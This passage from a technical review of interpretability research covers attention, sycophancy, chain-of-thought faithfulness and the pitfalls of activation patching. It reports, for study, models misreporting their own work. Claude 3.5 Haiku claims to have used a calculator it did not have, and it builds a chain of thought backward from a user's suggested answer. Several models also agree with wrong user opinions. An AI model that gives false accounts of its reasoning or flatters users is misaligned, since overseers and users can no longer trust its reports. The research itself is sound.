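- The harmful context might change which answer the model represents as correct. But a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93 per cent of cases.
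- The model might select the right option and then reverse its choice in a late layer. But the attention heads that normally copy the right option forward were already attending to the wrong one in many cases.
- Features related to refusal might interfere with those heads. This was the explanation that the evidence supported.

A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, and each can contain several features. Let *q*₁ stand for "an answer is needed" and *q*₂ for "refuse and redirect", a feature that is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. Let *k*₁ stand for "correct answer" and *k*₂ for "harm detection". The score is then

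(*q*₁ + *q*₂) · (*k*₁ + *k*₂) = *q*₁·*k*₁ + *q*₁·*k*₂ + *q*₂·*k*₁ + *q*₂·*k*₂

The first term is positive and draws attention to the right option. The last term is negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features, and is present only when both harm and refusal features are active. Together, the harm features on the right option and the refusal feature lower that option's attention score, often to about the level of the wrong option or below. The refusal feature hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature (*q*₂·*k*₁), so the model does not seem to suppress the right answer for being right.

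Suppressing the single "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Changing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the effect passes through attention. Suppressing the other feature in the pair, "harm detection", on the right option did not reliably help, although boosting it on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81 per cent. Anthropic suggests that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many layers and features.

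An ordinary attribution graph would miss this mechanism because it freezes attention. The researchers instead used tools from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explain attention scores through pairs of features. The researchers don't know how the behaviour arose, but the base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, got every question right even with the harmful statements.

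### Irrelevant text, persuasion and opinions

Irrelevant text can also change where a model's heads attend. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although it mentions no other city. The researchers searched five open models for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and gave less support to the right answer.

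These heads copied some content about computers, but that content did little to suppress "Berlin". The loss occurred mainly because the question contributed less. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head that attends more to "Computers" has less attention left for "Germany" and "capital". Two unrelated sources can therefore weaken each other's influence even if neither represents anything about the other.

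Kukreja and colleagues then stopped about ten heads in each of four models from attending to the extra context. Across four tasks, including maths problems with irrelevant sentences, this recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. Patching in the last token's residual stream from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 97.6 per cent, but that requires knowing which text is irrelevant.

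Persuasive text can redirect attention from one option to another. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions with four options in four families of open models. A few heads in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to. Earlier heads respond to keywords in a persuasive passage by changing a feature on the options, which draws the copying heads to the wrong one. This resembles the weakness in the harm study, where heads that normally carry the right answer forward also attend to another option.

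A user's opinion can have a similar effect. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) showed that patching in late-layer activations from a prompt without an opinion made models agree less with a mistaken user, while the reverse patch made them agree more. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked whether the opinion enters earlier than the answer. For questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until the user named a wrong option, they patched the last token's residual stream from the run without the opinion into the run with it.

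Patching began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. In a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two options, which changed the right letter without adding an opinion. Patching then had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves its answer, and biases that retrieval. Disabling a small set of early heads removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was spread over more heads.

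Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the model answered in its own words instead of choosing a letter. But Chen and colleagues found that when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing another answer, a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted a new one. Disabling the heads that carry a stated opinion may therefore do little to keep the model from changing its answer when a user only expresses doubt.

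## Does the written chain of thought show the real reasoning?

After answering 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a misleading account of its method. A chain of thought, by contrast, comes before the answer and serves as input to it, so the written steps could be a real part of the computation. A user's suggestion can also affect these steps. If the model starts from the suggestion and fills in steps that lead to it, its chain of thought looks like a calculation but doesn't describe the one that took place.

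### Three chains from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for three short chains of thought. In the first, the model had to compute the square root of 0.64. The graph indicated that the model got 0.8 by taking the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

The second problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, which suggests a guess. Graphs are incomplete, however, so a missing path is weaker evidence than a visible one. The graph may have missed, for instance, a preference for values near 1 and −1, where the cosines of random numbers tend to fall.

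In the third, the model again needed this cosine, which it would then multiply by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the model worked backward from the user's answer to get the cosine. Features for "4" (from the user's message) and "5" led to a feature for 4 divided by 5, which promoted 0.8. The written chain of thought presented the steps in the opposite order, giving 0.8 as the cosine and then multiplying it by 5 to get 4. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755.

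When the researchers inhibited the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. They also varied the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought always ended at the user's number. In the square root problem, the model always computed 8 as the root of 64 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

Lindsey and colleagues had a clear idea of what they would find in these prompts, so the examples don't show how well a graph would reveal a fabricated step that nobody suspected. The graphs also don't explain why the model used the suggestion at all, because they treat its attention patterns as fixed.

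### Why longer chains are harder

An attribution graph explains one token. Everything before that token counts as input, including text the model wrote itself. A graph for the final "4" in the cosine problem might therefore show only that the model multiplied 0.8 by 5. To find out where 0.8 came from, a researcher has to draw another graph for the "8".

A long chain of thought can have thousands of tokens, each with its own graph, and most are probably routine. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a way to reduce the work by drawing graphs only for selected tokens and combining them into one graph per sentence. But this method can't reveal problems at the tokens it skips.

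Activation patching is hard to apply to chains of thought because two chains usually differ in length and wording, so their positions don't match up. An intermediate result may also appear several times in a chain, so replacing the activations at one position leaves the other copies intact.

### Patching from a run with reasoning into one without

Patching only at the end of the text is one way to avoid the alignment problem. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this with features from sparse autoencoders. They used two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, and up to 1,000 pairs of prompts based on school maths problems. One prompt in each pair began with three worked solutions, and the other contained only the problem. They copied features from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second, at the last token in layer 2, and measured the probability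 of the right answer.

In the larger model, copying features usually raised the probability. In one setting, copying just two features multiplied it by about 25. In the smaller model, the effects varied widely and were often harmful. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The prompts differed by three worked examples, so the copied features may have carried information about the expected kind of answer rather than any step of reasoning. Randomly chosen features also often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs. The researchers take this to mean that useful information is spread over many features. It could also be because they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so feature 17 in one need not correspond to feature 17 in the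 other. They patched only one position, so they couldn't test whether any written step led to the next.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) patched in activations from the whole chain. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, 32 short maths problems, using one prompt that led it to write out its reasoning and another that led it to answer directly. Both prompts included a solved example containing the phrase "The answer is", so that the model would write the same phrase just before its own answer. The researchers then copied each attention head's output at each token of the chain, one at a time, into the direct run at the point where the answer was due.

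Patching any single head had no meaningful effect, so the researchers grouped the tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group and patched all of these together. This moved the direct run's output towards that of the run with reasoning. Activations from the chain for a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce it. So the heads carried some information specific to the problem and some general information, perhaps only that a number should come next.

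The researchers then set the chosen heads to zero and counted how many of the 32 problems the model still got right:

| Heads set to zero | With written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen by patching from the chain | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen by patching random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The heads chosen by patching from the chain matter a great deal when the model writes out its reasoning, but they also matter when it answers directly or solves a bare equation. The heads chosen using random activations matter almost as much. Dura and colleagues accept that they haven't isolated a circuit for reasoning, since some of these heads seem to help with other tasks, such as keeping the worked example separate from the problem.

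The method is also slow. Testing every head at one token of the chain took about 30 seconds on a single processor, so a chain of 1,000 tokens would take over eight hours, even with this very small model.

### From the reasoning to the answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied how the answer draws on the chain in three distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1, which had 1.5 to 8 billion weights and had learned to reason from R1's outputs. As the model wrote its answer, some attention heads in the middle layers attended first to the start of the reasoning and then moved forward through it. They often stopped at a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had begun to check its work.

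One of these heads helped explain a mistake by the smallest model. The model was asked to simplify 4(3*r*³ + 5*r* − 6) − 6(2*r*³ − *r*² + 4*r*), which equals 6*r*² − 4*r* − 24, but it left out the −24. Its reasoning included the unsupported statement "C is 0", where C was the constant term. As the model wrote this, the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0*r*³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The model had apparently confused the constant with the *r*³ term. The average over all heads mostly showed attention to nearby words and did not show this connection.

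Attention to a token does not prove that the token affected the answer, so Zhang and colleagues also used patching. For example, they asked a model whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, then asked the same about a hexagon. They padded the two chains of thought to the same length and gave them matching concluding phrases. Patching the activations at the number in that phrase from one run into the other moved the final answer by up to about half the gap between the runs. The effect faded in later layers, just as patches at the end of the answer began to work. This suggests that the middle layers carry the number from the reasoning to the answer.

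But the number in the concluding phrase is already the answer, so the experiment shows that these models use the conclusion they have written, without showing whether the earlier steps produced it.

### When the intermediate results appear

If a model settles on its answer before it starts writing, the answer should be readable from its activations at that point. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion weights. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The models were shown three solved examples with the steps written out, and they got nearly every problem right. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, token position and layer to predict the variable's value, always a single digit.

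Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe for A was right 18 per cent of the time, not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits. The best probe for B, which takes only one addition, was right 51 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 100 per cent for both during the written reasoning, first for B and then for A. The other eight models followed the same order. In problems with an extra variable that the answer didn't need, no probe predicted that variable's value correctly more than 44 per cent of the time.

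Probes show only what information is present, so Kudo and colleagues then patched Qwen2.5-7B with activations from a different problem, four layers and one equation at a time. Patching the equations in the written reasoning could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the original question had little effect. Each value the model calculated depended mainly on the most recent equation that contained the necessary information. When the model wrote "B = 5", for example, it relied on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" in its own reasoning, not the one in the question. In some other model families, the question still had a weak influence.

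This is good evidence that the models computed the intermediate results as they wrote them, at least for this task. But the task favoured faithful reasoning, because the examples prescribed the steps and the models apparently couldn't solve the problems before writing. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 within one forward pass, so its answer to that sum might not depend on any steps it writes.

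### Changing a chain can change how the model uses it

An obvious test of a written step is to edit it and see whether the rest changes to match. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, argue that the edit can itself alter the model's dependence on the step. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, on 256 additions of three-digit numbers. They put every chain into the same format, which for 152 + 326 would include these steps:

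152 + 300 = 452, 452 + 20 = 472, 472 + 6 = 478

Suppose a researcher changes the second step to begin "552 + 20". A model that relies on the written numbers should continue with 572, while one that gets the sum from elsewhere might still write 472. Across five kinds of step, the next number matched the edit 39.3 per cent of the time on average. Even when the model only had to repeat the final sum, it used the edited number just half the time.

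Kang and colleagues infer that, in at least half of these cases, the model had decided its answer independently of the chain. That inference is too strong, because the model could still have worked out the sum from the question and the unedited steps.

They next let the model continue freely after an edit and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3 per cent, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3.3 per cent, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 13.3 per cent, it gave the right answer without explaining why that answer disagreed with its steps, and in the remaining 10 per cent it invented a step to make up for the error. For instance, after an edit had turned 252 + 100 into 252 + 500, it subtracted 325 to reach the right total.

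A model that corrects an error in its chain of thought is clearly using what it has written. But a test that recorded only whether the final answer changed would count all such corrections as evidence that the chain didn't matter.

The researchers focused on the second addition in the chain to find out what happens inside the model. They first patched in the edited number one layer at a time. When they patched a layer between 5 and 19, the model usually continued with the number that matched the edit, but at earlier or later layers it mostly kept the original. A possible explanation is that early layers detect the inconsistency and later attention avoids the edited number, so a patch made after the early layers goes undetected.

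They tested this by fixing the attention patterns while the model read an edited chain. The result depended on where the patterns came from:

| Attention patterns | Next number matched the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own, free to change | 21.1% |
| From other problems with edited chains | 14.7% |
| From other problems with unedited chains | 73.3% |

When attention was fixed to its values from an ordinary run, the model usually followed the written number. Fixing attention is also an intervention, but the second row makes it unlikely that this alone caused the rise. The low figure in the first row therefore seems to underestimate how much the model relies on this step when the step is unaltered. The evidence comes mainly from one step in one simple task, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern.

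The result may partly explain why Kudo and colleagues found a stronger dependence on the chain. They changed activations within the model and left the text consistent, which may have made the model less likely to correct itself. Researchers compute attribution graphs from an unedited run with its own attention patterns, so the graphs avoid the problem until researchers test them by intervening in the model.

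### Methods that use only the text

Several methods measure how parts of a chain of thought affect each other without looking at features or attention heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had a model replace a sentence with a different one and continue to an answer, repeating this many times to measure how much the original sentence changed the distribution of answers. In two distilled R1 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty affected the answers more than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact.

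Resampling is less likely to introduce the kind of obvious error that Kang and colleagues did, because the model writes the new sentence itself. But resampling measures what would happen if the chain had gone differently, which isn't quite the same as what the original answer relied on. If the model would redo a missing calculation a few lines later, that calculation can get a low score even though the original answer used it.

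*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that deletes one sentence at a time from the chain and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. It measures how much each deletion changes the average log-probability of the tokens in each later sentence. If the average for sentence 7 is −0.2 in the full chain and −1.5 without sentence 3, the influence of sentence 3 on sentence 7 is −0.2 − (−1.5) = 1.3. The number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of sentences, so this takes much less compute than generating new continuations.

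Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five sets of problems. They deleted the sentences it ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. On this test, AttriCoT nearly always beat a related method from *Thought Anchors*, which masks sentences instead of deleting them. It also did far better than asking a language model to rank the sentences, even when that model had written the chain. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, since both rely on deleting sentences and measuring log-probabilities. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses redundancy, because removing either of two sentences that state the same result may have little effect.

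The scores also suggest that the models relied heavily on the question at the start of their reasoning, less as it developed, and more again in the second half, perhaps to check an answer against the original wording.

### Attribution graphs without internal features

Walker and Ewetz (2025) use "attribution graph" in a different sense in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. The nodes in their graphs are tokens or whole sentences rather than features inside the model. Their method, CAGE, takes scores from an existing technique, such as deleting a sentence and measuring the effect on later text. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the edges into each generated sentence add up to 1.

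The purpose is to trace an answer back to the prompt through the sentences in between. Suppose the answer gets 0.3 of its influence from prompt sentence P and 0.7 from a reasoning sentence R. If R in turn gets 0.2 from P and 0.8 from another prompt sentence, Q, the totals are:

P: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

Q: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

A method that measured only direct influence would give Q a score of zero, although Q matters more than P. For a whole chain, CAGE adds up the influence along routes of every length, using the same matrix formula that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune their graphs.

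Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In 17 of 20 comparisons on maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, CAGE spread credit more evenly over the relevant sentences than direct influence alone did. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. For these models, methods that follow only a few steps tend to credit the written reasoning and miss the part of the picture it came from.

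Discarding negative scores keeps the totals stable, but it also removes any sentence that made the answer less likely. For example, the graph would omit an objection that appears in the chain of thought and is later rejected. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

### What the text cannot show

Text-based methods are often enough to tell whether an answer depends on a particular sentence. They can cover a whole chain and don't require a transcoder. Even in the cosine problem, Lindsey and colleagues could show that the chain depended on the user's suggestion just by changing the suggested number.

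But the researchers had to suspect that the suggestion mattered before they could vary it, whereas an attribution graph for the "8" traces back to the suggestion even if nobody suspected it. The graph also includes a step the model never wrote, dividing 4 by 5. Deleting or resampling sentences could show that the suggestion mattered, but not how the model used it.

The guessed cosine is an even harder case for these methods. The later steps depend on the number the model wrote, so a text-based method would correctly rate that sentence as important, but it would give just as high a score if the model had calculated the number properly. Looking inside the model is most useful in cases like this, when the question is how the model produced a step rather than whether it later used it.

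Internal evidence also helps when editing a step in the chain of thought has no effect. The model may never have relied on that step, or it may have stopped relying on it because of the edit. Kang and colleagues could distinguish these two cases only by controlling the model's attention.

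## When does activation patching mislead?

Activation patching can mislead because later layers may respond to the patch itself, much as Kang and colleagues found that editing a written reasoning step can change how much the model relies on it. Patching can also mislead when the model has two ways to reach an answer, when the researcher picks an unsuitable prompt or measure, or when the patch creates a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

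### When one part can stand in for another

Suppose two attention heads each carry "Texas" to the last token of the Dallas prompt, and a later neuron promotes "Austin" if it receives the signal from at least one of them. Corrupting either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, because the other head still activates the neuron. Restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but a researcher who only corrupted the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

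This arrangement is called an OR gate. In an AND gate, like the earlier "Nobel Peace" example, the neuron needs both signals, and the results are reversed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third kind, the adder, in which each input contributes its own share. If each input is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the neuron's activation is:

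| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, one input corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, one input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adder | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising misses OR gates, and denoising misses AND gates. Most automated searches use noising. A search that removes connections one by one will drop the first input to an OR gate, because the output doesn't change, and keep the second, because the output now depends on it. Gradient estimates miss both inputs, because a small change to either has no effect while the other is present.

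Chen and colleagues recommend running both kinds of search and comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to adders. The two searches must be equally strict, or some adders end up in the wrong group. In the language models they tested, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions.

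### Self-repair

Both inputs to an OR gate are active from the start, but a later part of a model can also change its output to compensate when an earlier part is removed. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it by comparing what a part adds directly to the answer's logit with how far the logit falls when they remove that part. If a head directly adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3.

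In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed each layer in turn from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

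"Interpretability in the Wild", which reported the backup heads in GPT-2 small, suggested that they might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. But this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models in several families and tested the models on ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

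Some of the self-repair came from the rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30 per cent of self-repair. They warn that other apparent repairs may also be by-products of arithmetic.

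They think repair does limited damage to circuit-finding, because it is usually partial and a few heads matter far more than the rest. A search should still find the most important heads, but it could wrongly include or exclude borderline ones.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is already present in the undamaged model. If a later part always opposes a signal in proportion to its strength, weakening the signal will also weaken the opposition. To test this, they had four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' signal in steps, where λ = 1 is its normal value, 0 is halfway to its value for the opposite statement, and −1 is that opposite value. They found that a later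 part's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

*E*(λ) = *b* + γλ

Here *b* is what the part contributes at the halfway point, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The part contributes −1.0 in the normal run, 0.5 at the halfway point and 2.0 when the signal is reversed. Comparing only the first and last values would suggest that a backup had taken over, even though *b* and γ never changed.

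Of the 81 later directions the researchers tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. The lines also predicted intermediate steps that the researchers had not used to fit them, with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range. But the researchers had chosen directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so other parts of the models may respond differently. The responses also follow a straight line only when the signal is within its normal range.

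Other evidence also suggests that opposition is a normal part of how models work. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in ordinary runs of five out of seven model families, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer has just written. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. But the paper did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the original backup heads.

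Self-repair can also have different immediate causes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copying became almost inactive, while backup heads contributed more. The backup heads did not respond when only their direct input from the retrieval heads was removed, so their response must also depend on other routes.

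Varying the strength of a patch helps to distinguish a part that constantly opposes from one that switches on. To find backups, researchers can remove the main parts first and then look for other parts whose effects grow. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave a known backup head about a 60 per cent chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. Ranking them by how much their effects grew after the three name mover heads were removed raised this to 94 per cent.

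### The choice of prompts and measures

Activation patching can reveal a different circuit depending on which words in the prompt are changed. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" in the two-name task, and patching missed most of the three name mover heads. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every method they tried found all three.

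They also compared random noise with matched replacements, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they added noise to the subject, the effect of restoring MLP layers at its last token peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak was only half to a fifth as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. This weakens the evidence from causal tracing that facts are recalled in a narrow band of layers. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since replacements gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

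Adding noise may disrupt more than the information it is meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda found that on ordinary two-name prompts, the name mover heads gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise made the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 26 per cent going to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then closed the whole gap in logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

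The choice of measure can hide parts of the model that work against the right answer. After a swap, the average probability of the original answer in their experiment was 3 per cent, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant lowering the probability by at least 2.7 points. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 2.2 points, so they missed it. They detected both using logit difference, which has no such floor.

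The choice between the two measures also affects which tokens appear to matter. With matched replacements on the factual prompts, patches at the subject's last token had 4.3 times the total effect of patches at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference.

### States that never occur in ordinary use

A patched run mixes activations from two prompts, and the mixture may not match the activations any real text would produce. Suppose two numbers in a layer are always equal, for example (1, 1) on one prompt and (3, 3) on another. Patching only the first gives (3, 1), which the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, swapping individual coordinates will produce unnatural states if repeated often enough. It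 also finds such states with three common intervention methods.

These states can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. The danger is that a patch may produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction rather than a whole component. If *h* is the original activation, *h*′ the one from the other prompt and *v* a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

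*h* + ((*h*′ − *h*) · *v*) *v*

They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input, *x*. It first computes three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and then its output:

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

Only the third number carries the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches from a run on 5 along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch does not change the third number. It adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

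The patch produces the output the researcher would expect if this direction carried the input, even though the first number never affects the output and the second is always zero in ordinary use. It does this by using the difference between the runs in the first number to make the second nonzero, which changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They applied it to an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and to the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from what came next. For the MLP, this was the part that the layer's output weights cancel; for the residual stream, it was the part that the name movers' queries ignore.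 The table gives the resulting reduction in the logit difference, where more than 100 per cent means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average:

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole layer slightly favored the right answer. A direction found after replacing the layer's weights with random ones had an even stronger effect. These results suggest that the original direction was not part of how the model normally does the task.

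The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had found little effect. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. These changes had almost no effect once the disconnected part of that direction was removed. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant path, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

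### The dispute over the "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and call such cases "facts about how networks work". They point out that in the tiny network, the test for an illusion also rejects the right direction, (0, 0, 1). After they remove the direction's disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

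Their calculation doesn't rescale the remaining direction to length 1. With rescaling, both the right direction and the misleading one give an output of 5 again. Without it, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect and the right one only 20 per cent. The test is therefore useless in this network, which has only one connected direction to find. But in GPT-2 it clearly separates the MLP direction from the residual stream direction, so the objection is stronger against the illustration than against the experiment.

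Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single part can matter without changing the answer, because several parts often contribute to the same signal. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply learn to return one answer. The criticism is fair for that experiment, but it doesn't affect the comparison with ROME.

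Both sides accept that these patches can change the output, but they disagree about whether a normally inactive path is a discovery about the model or a false explanation. Such a path may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't explain an answer the model gave without being patched.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because all information at a token position passes through it, and checking which later parts of the model read those directions. For the two-name task, DAS found a direction there that closely matched the one the name movers' attention was most sensitive to. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting misleading patches by adding pathways to real models that have no effect on ordinary test prompts, so researchers know in advance which patches produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

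### Finding a part without knowing what it does

Even when a patch reflects the model's normal computation, a large effect doesn't show what the patched component does. The component may only pass on a result from an earlier layer, or it may matter for almost any task. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly affects the output regardless of the question, so its importance for a factual prompt is not evidence that it stores the fact.

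Patching several layers together makes each layer's role harder to determine. Meng and colleagues restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in some of their causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of three, five or ten layers and found a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring them all may block corrupted information that would otherwise pass between them.

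Comparing the effects of patching a component's input and output can help to distinguish creating information from passing it on. Wu and colleagues used DAS to make this comparison in one layer of GPT-2, for information about the order of the two names. Patching changed the answer as intended 11 per cent of the time at the layer's input, 48 per cent at the output of its attention heads and 69 per cent at the layer's output. This suggests that attention in that layer adds most of the information. But when they looked for a direction in each head separately, patching never changed the answer as intended, and even patching the two most important heads together did so less than 20 per cent of the time.

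## When does an attribution graph misdescribe the model?

The edges of an attribution graph are exact only for the local replacement model. A graph can therefore leave out part of what the original model does, or show steps that the original model never takes. Omissions are common, and they are easier to notice than spurious steps.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases they published, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The estimate depends on their own choice of prompts and sense of what is satisfying, so it's only a rough guide to the method's success rate.

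Error nodes can hide important parts of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. A transcoder learns from ordinary text and copies the model badly on text like this, although strange prompts are often the ones that most need explaining. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes hide the important circuits in many other cases.

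Better transcoders should help, but progress is hard to judge. Zhuo and colleagues raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 when they let active features move between layers. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that its replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights agreed with the original on 98.7 per cent of tokens, compared with 50 per cent for the 18-layer model in 2025. But the 2025 test included only tokens that were fairly hard for the original model to predict, while the newer one used prompts for particular memory tasks.

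Graphs also omit inactive features, and sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport partly because features for known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. The graph for "Basketball" would not normally include those suppressed features. To find them, researchers had to compare prompts about Jordan with prompts about the unknown Michael Batkin.

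### What attention moved, and why it looked there

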